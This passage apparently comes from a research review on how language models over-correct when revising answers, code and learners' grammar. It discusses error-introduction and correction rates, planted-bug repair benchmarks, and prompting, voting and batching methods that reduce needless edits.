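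In 69.6% of the harmful changes, the model had first criticised a correct answer and then revised it to suit the criticism. These are false corrections, and they far outnumber the next cause, needless changes to rounding or precision (8.7%). Much of the EIR in this study therefore comes from the checking and not from the rewriting. If a reviser changes only what the verifier flags, then

$$\mathrm{EIR}=P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{correct})\times P(\text{broken}\mid\text{correct and flagged})$$

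An EIR of 0.05, as in the first example above, results when the verifier wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts and the reviser introduces errors into half of them. The EIR would fall if the verifier raised fewer false alarms or if the reviser could ignore them. Telling the reviser to make small edits may not help much, since changing a correct number to a wrong one is already a very small edit.

Fixing a real error also has two parts, finding it and correcting it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong without revealing the right ones. Picking again at random would have corrected 33.3% of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and a Claude model 37.2%, but GPT-4o only matched chance and two weaker models corrected about 17%. The ECR can therefore be low even when every error is correctly flagged.

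*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own work, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. With RARR, which looks for outside evidence, it corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. The paper concludes that both methods correct errors effectively with few misjudgments, but whether these rates are good enough depends on the questions. When the rates are combined with the model's baseline accuracy on each dataset, Chain-of-Verification should add about 19 points on GPQA, where Claude started at 32.3%. On AQUA and HotpotQA, where it started at 81.3% and 88.3%, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.2 points, which is negligible on samples of around a hundred questions. RARR still gains 5.7 and 2.0 points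 on those two datasets, mostly because it changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

For newer models, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports the shares of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong after one self-review. The rates can be calculated from these shares. The tasks are satisfying logic formulas (SAT), hard reasoning problems (BBEH) and expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

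| Model and task | Accuracy before | ECR | EIR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 |

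In the Humanity's Last Exam row, Claude Haiku abandoned more than three quarters of its correct answers, but its accuracy still rose because it had few correct answers to lose. Many of those answers were presumably guesses, which the second pass replaced with other guesses. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a reviser preserves correct answers. On SAT, the same model kept all its correct answers, probably because a proposed solution is easy to check by substituting it into the formula.

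Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and one of yes-or-no reasoning questions. Only those with an EIR below about 0.5% did not lose accuracy: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 was among those that got worse. This threshold varies with the model's accuracy and the share of errors it fixes. The condition requires an EIR of about 0.5% or less for a model that is right 95% of the time and fixes a tenth of its errors, but allows a much higher EIR when the drafts are less accurate. Liu and Meng also changed the EIR directly, which is better evidence than a comparison between models. An instruction to verify the answer before revising it cut GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

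However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found that prompts that make a model better at keeping correct answers can make it worse at fixing wrong ones, and vice versa. A change to the training data improved both. Some recent models seem to avoid this trade-off on particular tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second try at classifying astronomical events when they had been unsure of their first answer. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many answers with no visible damage to correct ones. GPT-5.4 fixed six answers and broke three, a gain of 8.6 points but a loss of 18.75% of its correct answers. These counts are too small to rank the models.

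### What the model leaves out

The long-run formula needs constant rates, but there are good reasons to expect them to change between rounds. Yang and colleagues showed each model only its latest answer, which makes every round the same task. A loop like Self-Refine adds all the earlier drafts and criticisms to the prompt, so the task changes from round to round. The ECR also falls because easy errors are fixed first, even if the reviser stays the same. Suppose half of 20 wrong answers have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The ECR is 0.30 in the first round but 0.17 in the second, when 4 fixable and 10 unfixable answers are left.

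The evidence on drift is mixed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, nearly all the benefit came from the first of up to five revisions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's and Claude's kept rising, reaching 68% and 61% by the third. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied repeated code repair with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. That fits the selection effect, since the tasks still failing after a few rounds are no longer a representative sample.

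Final accuracy is also hard to predict when the steps in a chain differ, so it is safer to measure the whole chain. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 check and fix answers that Mistral had produced with Llama's help, and predicted the result by combining rates measured for each step. On one held-out set, rates pooled across problem types overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each problem type reduced those errors to 2 and 6 points.

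The model has a more basic limitation for minimal editing because it scores a whole answer as right or wrong. If the only test is the opening year, both revisions of the Carrow paragraph count as one incorrect answer made correct, and the claim about the ferry's winter closures doesn't affect the score. A later round that keeps 1932 and rewrites everything else counts as no change, so the EIR can be zero however much the rest of the text changes.

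Applying the same arithmetic to the claims inside a text recovers part of this. A chapter with 200 factual claims, one of them wrong, is 99.5% accurate, so the ratio of ECR to EIR has to exceed 199 for revision to raise accuracy. Even a reviser that is certain to fix the error gains nothing if its rewrite spoils one of the other 199 claims. Editing only the wrong claim and whatever depends on it avoids almost all of that risk. However, the calculation counts every claim equally and does not measure changes to tone, emphasis or style.

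## Experiments with planted errors

To test whether a model changes more than it has to, researchers can introduce an error in one place in a correct text and ask the model to fix it. Reversing that error is a known small fix, so a much larger edit needs an explanation. Code suits this design better than prose because a test suite can confirm both that the error matters and that the repair works. The design also measures how much a reviser changes while reaching a correct answer, which the two-state model leaves out.

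### Four hundred damaged functions

Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program altered each solution by a fixed rule, for example turning < into <=, swapping + for −, shifting an index by one or removing a check for empty input. It made one change in 232 functions and two in the other 168. An altered function stayed in the set only if it failed its tests. The functions have 10 executable lines on average and 34 at most, and reversing the changes never requires editing more than two lines.

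Zhu and colleagues gave each model the task description and the damaged function, and asked it to say what was wrong and fix it. They did not tell the model where the bug was. They then recorded the pass rate, the excess edit distance and the added cognitive complexity.

The off-by-one bug for which GPT-5.4 added 60 lines came from this kind of task. To test whether the task caused such a large edit, Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 frontier models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the size of the patch for the same bug can depend heavily on the model.

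The full evaluation shows the same spread. These are some of the models without extended reasoning, first with the plain request and then with an added clause asking them to keep the original code:

| Model | Pass rate | Excess distance | Pass rate with clause | Excess distance with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 91.2% | 0.049 |
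| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

With the plain request, GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. In a function of 110 tokens, about the average length here, GPT-5.5 would change roughly 35 tokens and Opus 4.7 roughly 10, while undoing the planted error takes about two. GPT-5.5 also added 0.79 points of cognitive complexity per working repair, against 0.08 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 fixed more of the bugs, so a high pass rate does not require large edits.

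Newer models in both families mostly edit less. Excess distance was 0.278 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.397 for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, both well above their successors' scores. But with reasoning switched on, Opus 4.7 made slightly larger edits than Opus 4.6 (0.075 against 0.060).

### The effect of one clause

Zhu and colleagues compared two prompts in 50 settings, counting a model with and without reasoning as two settings. The plain prompt ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The second continued with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and was otherwise identical. With the added instruction, average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess distance fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them.

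The models that made the most excess edits tended to improve the most. GPT-5.5 with reasoning nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7 had little to cut. The pass rate also rose modestly, which suggests that editing more cautiously did not leave more bugs unfixed, and that some of the larger edits had been breaking working code.

Both versions of the prompt ask the model to "complete my function", although the function is already complete, and describe the code as what the user has written "so far". These phrases could encourage additions. They can't explain the difference between the versions, but a user who simply asks for a bug fix might see less over-correction than the plain condition suggests.

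Stricter wording reduced the edits further in a test on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Request | Pass rate | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit reduced excess changes by four fifths without lowering the pass rate. But none of the planted bugs needs more than two changed lines, so the limit could not prevent a correct repair. If a wrong date appeared in eight places, the same limit would leave it only partly corrected.

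### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning did not consistently improve the results. For GPT-5.5, it left excess distance unchanged and raised added complexity from 0.79 to 1.02. GPT-5.4 edited more with reasoning when the request was plain (0.395 against 0.327 without), but less when the request included the preservation clause (0.226 against 0.285). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 made smaller edits with reasoning under both requests, though most of the differences were slight.

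Model size did not predict unnecessary changes any better. Zhu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally fixed more bugs, but excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models fixed so few bugs that their averages mean little. Greater ability seems to have no reliable effect on how much a model changes beyond the repair.

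### What the extra edits do

To see what over-correction consists of, Zhu and colleagues enlarged the set to 2,000 damaged functions and collected 10,000 repairs from five frontier models. Of these, 8,195 passed, and 530 of the passing repairs had an excess distance of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 generated a list of categories and labelled each repair without access to the name of the model that had made it. A repair can belong to several categories.

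| Kind of over-correction | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Asked to fix a check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing and handling for other kinds of input |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
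| Feature accretion | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 corrected two values in a plotting function and added mean lines, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a hard-coded word list in case the usual one was missing |

Contract drift is the most worrying of these. The repair passed its tests, but a program that reads the processor log line by line would fail on the new format. The Carrow rewrite did the same kind of damage in prose when it changed the claim about the ferry. Contract drift also occurs in smaller edits. When GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs, it found contract drift in 17.9% of those with an excess above 0 and up to 0.1, and in 29.3% of those between 0.1 and 0.3. However, these labels are the least certain, because five models that labelled a sample of 500 repairs agreed well on the other categories but only moderately on contract drift, with a kappa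 of 0.40.

The shares also depend on which models made the repairs. GPT-5.5 made 213 of the 530 large repairs, and without them defensive generalisation falls to 53.0% while data-flow rewriting rises to 69.7%. These figures imply that about four fifths of GPT-5.5's large repairs included defensive additions. The 530 large repairs are only 6.5% of all passing repairs, and almost a third of passing repairs had no excess at all, so over-correction is common across models but does not happen in every repair.

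Models over-correct some types of bug more than others. Errors in slice bounds, which select a stretch of a list, led to an average excess of 0.353, the highest of any type, although models fixed 87.4% of them. List indexing (0.244), sort order (0.239) and comparisons (0.210) came next. Slice errors occur in only three of the original 400 tasks, so their top ranking is uncertain, but the high pass rate suggests that models don't over-correct merely because a bug is hard. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity. A list index that is off by one may be a slip, or the programmer may never have considered short lists, and a model that interprets the error the second way will add checks for short lists.

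### Programs with several bugs

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* instead uses language models to write the bugs. They are told to make a realistic mistake of a given type, and the benchmark keeps a bug only if the program then fails its tests. The main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. A second set of 484 programs has bugs that span several adjacent lines, and nearly half of these programs are files from real repositories, up to 1,222 lines long. The main evaluation firmly instructed every model to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and not write a new solution.

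The table gives each model's precision (over edited lines) and recall (over planted bugs).

| Set and model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Single-line: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Single-line: DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Single-line: GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Multi-line: Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
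| Multi-line: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Multi-line: GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Multi-line: GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

Of the nine models tested on the single-line set, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has the highest pass rate but the second-lowest precision. On the multi-line set, GPT-5.5 passes the tests more often than Opus 4.7 but edits less precisely. The better debugger of these two therefore differs between the two evaluations, but GPT-5.5 changes more than it should in both.

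The single-line scores come from difficult cases, because the benchmark leaves out 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those programs included, Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision is 78.1% and GPT-5.1-Codex's is 50.3%, and the models' ranking stays the same.

Results from a pilot for the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* are in some tension with Zhu and colleagues' findings on simple bugs. In the pilot, frontier models scored at least 90% on both precision and pass rate when the bugs were mechanical operator swaps, much like those Zhu and colleagues planted. The instructions and scoring probably explain most of the difference. A model can score well more easily when it is told plainly to make minimal edits and allowed a line or two of slack than when it is told to "fix and complete" a function and penalized for every extra token.

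Feedback from failed attempts did not make the edits more precise. On 500 of the single-line programs, models could revise a failed repair up to three times, and in one version they also received the tests and error messages. More programs passed and models fixed more of the bugs, but precision mostly stayed level or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision among the systems with test feedback, at only about 50%. A verifier that reports a remaining error without marking the faulty line seems to lead models to change more.

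Unneeded edits also introduce errors. In a sample of failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but broke something else. These programs would count as never fixed in the two-state model, although a smaller edit would have fixed them.

### Why models do it

Zhu and colleagues describe over-correction as the model misunderstanding the task. It behaves as if the user had asked for robust code, when the user wanted the original code with the error removed. Their main evidence is the prompt experiment. The added clause gave no information about the bug, so it could hardly have reduced excess edits in all 50 settings if models were unable to make small repairs. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found a consistent effect when it removed the request for minimal edits from its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's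 fell below 20%.

But the clause removed only a third of the average excess. GPT-5.5 with the clause still edited more than twice as heavily as Opus 4.7 without it. Both models were given the same wording, so misunderstanding the task can't fully explain the excess unless something else explains why one model misunderstands so much more than the other. The firm instructions in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* are even harder to misread, yet GPT-5.1-Codex's precision under them was below 40%.

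The explanation also fits added input checks better than rewritten code, since a programmer asked for robust code would add checks but wouldn't need to rebuild a working calculation. The benchmark's developers inspected passing repairs, produced under the minimal-edit instruction, that had fixed every bug but also made unneeded edits. Only 9.8% had added a redundant check, while 66.8% had altered correct code. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the taxonomy of 530 repairs, which covered different models and selected repairs differently. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if an instruction to preserve the code suppresses additions more easily than it suppresses rewriting.

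Training probably causes the rest. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair code, rewarding correct results without penalizing large edits. They counted a repair as precise if it was correct and changed no more lines than the reference fix. On 164 Python functions with hand-planted bugs, the training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass rate from 86.3% to 89.8% but lowered its share of precise repairs from 60.7% to 47.4%. On 352 programs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4% while the share of precise repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

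The model had learned to rewrite more even though users' requests had not changed. Under such a reward, a rewrite that passes scores as highly as a one-line fix, and a model that cannot reliably locate the bug may score higher by solving the whole task again. Training therefore probably sets how much a model rewrites by default, and instructions can probably partly reverse this effect. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely commercial models' training resembles this experiment, so applying the Qwen result to GPT-5.5 is a guess.

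Ke and colleagues also found that asking for minimal changes helped only partly. On the Python functions, it raised precise repairs from 52.2% to 62.6% for GPT-4 and from 44.9% to 63.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Verilog, GPT-4's precise repairs rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its pass rate dropped from 69.5% to 56.0%. The small gain in pass rate that Zhu and colleagues saw may therefore not carry over to a language the model handles less well.

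### How far the results carry

The audit of high-excess repairs showed that the known fix isn't always the only small one, so average excess somewhat overstates needless editing. This can't explain much of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, since both repaired the same functions. Even the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which has tests, can miss an equally small repair that differs from its own.

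It is less clear whether planted bugs resemble natural ones. Experienced programmers tried to distinguish 100 bugs in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* from 100 in DebugBench, an older collection, and were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The paper presents this as a comparison with naturally occurring bugs but elsewhere describes DebugBench as synthetic, so the test may only have compared two kinds of artificial bug.

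Results on real repositories are more mixed. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The median system's successful patches made 122% more changes than the developers' own. Asking for minimal patches hardly reduced this, and the existing remedies tested, including prompting, shrank patches only by losing between 49 and 217 solved issues across four systems. The effect of one clause on a ten-line function evidently doesn't carry over to an agent working through a whole repository.

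However, a larger patch isn't necessarily an over-correction. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 6,728 successful patches on the same benchmark and removed each block of changes in turn, counting a block as needed if the tests failed without it. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in a model's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in the developers' patches.

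That study is also the only one that tests current models. The two large planted-bug evaluations stop at the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their rankings may no longer hold. On the repository issues, the share of needed code was 90.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, 88.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the Claude and GPT models were nearly tied. But this measure would miss much of what the planted-bug tests detect. If a model rewrites a whole function as one continuous block, removing the block also removes the fix, so the entire rewrite counts as needed.

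The comparison with developers also depends on the tests. A third of the developers' own code blocks counted as unneeded under the tests alone. Goel and colleagues added checks on how the programs behaved and also credited code that matched the behaviour of the developers' patch. This raised the needed share to 97.0% for developers and 92.5% for the models, so the result then favoured the developers. Some model-written blocks weren't needed to pass the tests, but 89% of those checked changed what the program did, so a reviewer couldn't safely skip them.

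These experiments are even less direct evidence about prose. Someone could plant a wrong date in a paragraph and would know the smallest fix, but no test suite could confirm that a reworded sentence still makes the same claim. Human readers would have to check that, or model judges like the ones that missed planted changes once the surrounding text had been reworded. The bug reports in these experiments are also vaguer than many flagged issues in prose. The models knew only that the code was faulty, whereas the editor of the Carrow paragraph knows which year is wrong and what should replace it. The models may have rewritten some of the code because they didn't know where the error was, and a precise report would remove that reason.

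## Grammar and translation corrections judged against human work

Research on grammar and translation uses real errors, unlike tests with planted bugs, which have known fixes but aren't mistakes anyone actually made. The sentences were written by learners or produced by translation systems, and people then corrected or rated them. Their corrections and ratings show which errors people notice and how they fix them. But a human correction shows only one acceptable fix, and most faulty sentences have several.

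Goto and colleagues give the example of a learner who wrote "when the semester start, students can not get away from the sunshine". The human corrector changed "start" to "starts", which the grammar requires, and "get away from" to "get over", which is a guess at the learner's meaning and not an obvious improvement. A model that changes only "start" gets credit for half of the needed corrections when it is scored against the human's.

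Human correctors also miss errors, and a model scored against their corrections loses points for fixing what they missed. Staruch and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to remove stray spaces from the corrected sentences in three standard datasets, and in 6% to 8% of them the model also changed the wording. When they checked samples of these changes, 72% to 81% were necessary, mostly because the corrector had overlooked an error. They estimate that at least 5% to 6% of the human corrections are wrong.

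Reference translations can be weak too. In WMT's 2025 campaign, judges rated the human references alongside the machine output. Lavie and colleagues report that the English–Russian reference ranked between 9th and 11th of 19, and the English–Chinese one between 11th and 13th. A correction in those languages can therefore improve a translation while moving it away from the reference.

### Grammatical or fluent

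"My brother has a big love for trains" is grammatical, but a native speaker probably wouldn't write it. A minimal editor leaves it alone, while a fluency editor changes it to "My brother loves trains".

The case for leaving the rest of a text alone comes largely from teaching. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, point out that corrections are meant to help learners revise their own errors while keeping their intended meaning. A learner who gets back a rewritten paragraph can't tell which changes repaired mistakes and which only reflect taste. The field prefers missing an error to making a wrong change, but teaching doesn't clearly support that preference. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, argue that feedback exists to make students aware of their mistakes, so a corrector that overlooks many of them also fails.

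Correcting for fluency is easier to justify when the text is for a reader other than a teacher. Someone applying for a job in a second language probably wants the letter to sound natural, and an editor that fixed only the verb endings would serve them poorly.

Language models tend to rewrite for fluency even when asked only to correct grammar. Staruch and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the next word in a large body of text. Most of that text is fluent, so a learner's phrasing is often improbable even when it is grammatical. When a model reaches "has" in the sentence about trains, it can copy the word or write the likelier "loves". If it writes "loves", the rest of the sentence has to fit that word. They add that training to follow instructions gives the model further freedom to rephrase.

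This plausibly explains the direction of the error, but these studies did not test it directly, and it can't explain the size, because models that all learned by predicting the next word differ a good deal in how much they change. In Karpo and Chernodub's experiments, Gemini 3.1-Pro changed 8.9% of the words in learners' sentences and Claude Opus 4.6 changed 6.1%, with the same prompt. Older grammar correctors, which label each word "keep", "delete" or "replace", tend to make too few corrections. On CWEB-G, a test set of website text with few errors, Goto and colleagues found that one of these, GECToR, had 56.1% precision and 28.3% recall, while Llama 3.1 8B had 19.8% precision and 61.5% recall.

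Asking a model for minimal edits tends to raise precision and lower recall, and doesn't always improve the overall score. Karpo and Chernodub compared a plain request to fix all errors with one that required minimal edits and banned paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, but its recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7%, and its F0.5 fell from 56.2 to 55.8. The other six models' F0.5 scores rose by between 1.1 and 10.9 points, though their recall also fell.

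Researchers can train a model to make smaller corrections, but many users have access only to a commercial model whose weights they can't change. Three recent methods don't change those weights.

### Voting on edits

Goto and colleagues' method assumes that a model repeats itself when it fixes grammar and varies when it polishes. There are few ways to repair "the semester start" and many ways to make the rest of the sentence smoother. They therefore sample $k$ corrected versions of a sentence from one model and use a program to extract the set of edits $E_i$ from each version. An edit $e$ survives if it appears in at least $\tau$ of the versions:

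$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[e\in E_i]\ \ge\ \tau$$

The program then applies the surviving edits to the original sentence, and the result may be a version the model never generated. This helps when every sample contains some needless change, because choosing the best whole sample would keep at least one.

When Llama 3.1 8B generated eight versions of the semester sentence and an edit needed two votes to be kept, the output still changed "travelling" to "traveling", contracted "can not" and made "beach" plural. When an edit needed seven votes, only the change to "starts" remained.

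The experiments covered nine test sets in seven languages, using $k=8$ and a threshold chosen for each set on separate development data. The table shows results for two models on the three English sets. The first number in each pair comes from a single ordinary output and the second from the vote.

| Test set and model | Votes required | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G (few errors), Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
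| CWEB-G, Qwen3-8B | 8 | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 | 38.5 → 42.9 |
| BEA-2019 (essays), Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
| BEA-2019, Qwen3-8B | 7 | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| JFLEG (fluency), Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 72.5 → 69.1 | 65.0 → 66.1 | 70.8 → 68.5 |
| JFLEG, Qwen3-8B | 1 | 76.7 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 60.5 | 72.5 → 70.6 |

Voting helps most on text that needs few corrections. On the fluency set, the best threshold for Qwen3-8B was a single vote, which accepts every edit the model proposed even once. The other languages mostly follow the same pattern. Voting raised scores for Hindi and Ukrainian, where the human correctors changed about one word per sentence. For German, with nearly three changes per sentence, voting lowered Gemma 3 12B's recall from 53.9% to 39.6% and barely changed its precision. Czech is an exception because voting raised the F0.5 of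 all three models even though the sentences needed many corrections.

Some of the improvement comes from removing extraneous text rather than from reducing over-correction. Small models often add comments such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence", and Llama's ordinary output for the semester sentence continued into an unrelated new exercise. Voting removes such text because it differs from sample to sample. Removing it probably accounts for much of Llama's gain on JFLEG, a test set that rewards heavy editing, where its GLEU score rose from 36.2 to 58.5.

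Voting also measures consistency, which only partly overlaps with correctness. Goto and colleagues found that precision tends to rise with the number of votes, but even when all eight samples had to agree, about 59% of Gemma's edits on CWEB-G did not match the human correction. Some of those edits may have been valid alternatives, and others must be habitual changes, such as switching to American spelling. Because the method counts each edit separately, it could also keep only half of a correction that needs two changes.

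The method uses eight outputs per sentence, although on BEA-2019 the benefit levelled off at about four. It makes the result depend less on the wording of the prompt. Over ten prompts, the standard deviation of Gemma's F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set fell from 2.6 to 1.2, and the average rose from 43.9 to 50.7.

### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub found their remedy by accident when they put several sentences into each request to save time and money and noticed that the corrections improved. They then tested seven models on 4,384 sentences from BEA-2019, with between 1 and 120 unrelated sentences per request. In the prompt, they requested minimal edits, gave eight worked examples, listed 25 categories of grammatical error and forbade any change outside those categories.

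| Model | Words changed (1 → 120 sentences) | Precision | Recall | F0.5 with 1, 15 and 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.1% → 5.6% | 66.5 → 69.0 | 41.3 → 38.7 | 59.3, 60.5, 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 8.9% → 6.0% | 59.0 → 64.9 | 52.5 → 37.8 | 57.5, 58.4, 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.8% → 5.8% | 57.6 → 65.7 | 48.4 → 38.4 | 55.5, 57.6, 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.9% → 5.8% | 55.1 → 63.8 | 44.2 → 37.4 | 52.5, 55.8, 55.9 |
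| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% → 6.5% | 62.7 → 64.4 | 36.5 → 40.7 | 54.8, 57.6, 57.7 |
| Gemini 3-Flash | 9.5% → 9.8% | 54.7 → 53.4 | 53.1 → 53.3 | 54.4, 55.2, 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% → 1.6% | 55.1 → 65.9 | 32.8 → 11.4 | 48.5, 48.5, 33.6 |

Five of the seven models edited less in large batches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited slightly more and still improved, and Gemini 3-Flash hardly changed. The strongest models gain only one or two points in F0.5, because they make fewer needless changes but also miss more errors. Qwen3-8B went much further in this direction. With 120 sentences per request, it left 81% of them unchanged, compared with 44% when they were sent one at a time, and found only a ninth of the errors.

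Fluency also fell when models corrected sentences in batches. Every model got its highest automatic fluency score when it corrected one sentence at a time, and Gemini 3.1-Pro's score fell from 0.54 to 0.35 in the largest batches. Large batches are therefore a poor choice for someone who wants natural English.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer prompt spreads the model's attention more thinly, leaving enough for plain errors but too little for polishing. They present this as a conjecture and didn't test it. Sonnet's behaviour doesn't fit it well.

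Adding the list of error categories to a prompt that already had worked examples improved the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but worsened those of the other five models. Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 refine the prompt for each family of models, with some guidance from a researcher. Claude examined the errors on the development set, proposed one change at a time and kept a change only if the score rose. The refined prompt for Gemini replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, and an instruction not to change most word choices.

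With that prompt and 15 sentences per request, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with about 56.5 for a plain request. The best single model trained for the task, by Staruch and colleagues, scored 78.7. Batching did little for Gemini in the table, so most of the improvement came from telling the model in detail which changes the human correctors would have made.

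The refined prompts may therefore have steered the models toward one group's habits. CoNLL-2014, an older test set with different correctors, provides a partial check. Gemini 3.1-Pro's refined prompt improved its score by 5.5 points on BEA-2019 and 4.5 on CoNLL-2014, so most of the gain carried over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.1 points on BEA-2019 but lost 0.4 on CoNLL-2014. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be noise. Prompts also transfer badly to weak models. The one written for Gemini cut Qwen3-8B's recall to 7%.

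### Over-correcting on purpose

Park and colleagues instead asked the large model for more changes. They prompted GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and removed an earlier instruction to preserve the sentence structure. T5, a much smaller model, then received both the original sentence and the over-corrected one and wrote the final version.

T5 was trained on two kinds of target, the human correction and a "recovered target". The recovered target kept only those of GPT-3.5's changes that matched the human correction and restored the original wording everywhere else. Training on the human correction helps T5 learn to fix errors GPT-3.5 missed, and training on the recovered target helps it learn to undo changes GPT-3.5 shouldn't have made.

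| Stage, BEA-2019 test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to over-correct | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Repair trained on human corrections only | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Repair trained on recovered targets only | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Repair trained on both | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The repair step removed most of the needless changes and kept nearly all of the useful ones. It scored higher than the fine-tuned language models of up to 20 billion parameters that Park and colleagues used for comparison, although T5 has only 770 million. On CoNLL-2014 it scored below the best of those models, with an F0.5 of 65.1 against 67.9.

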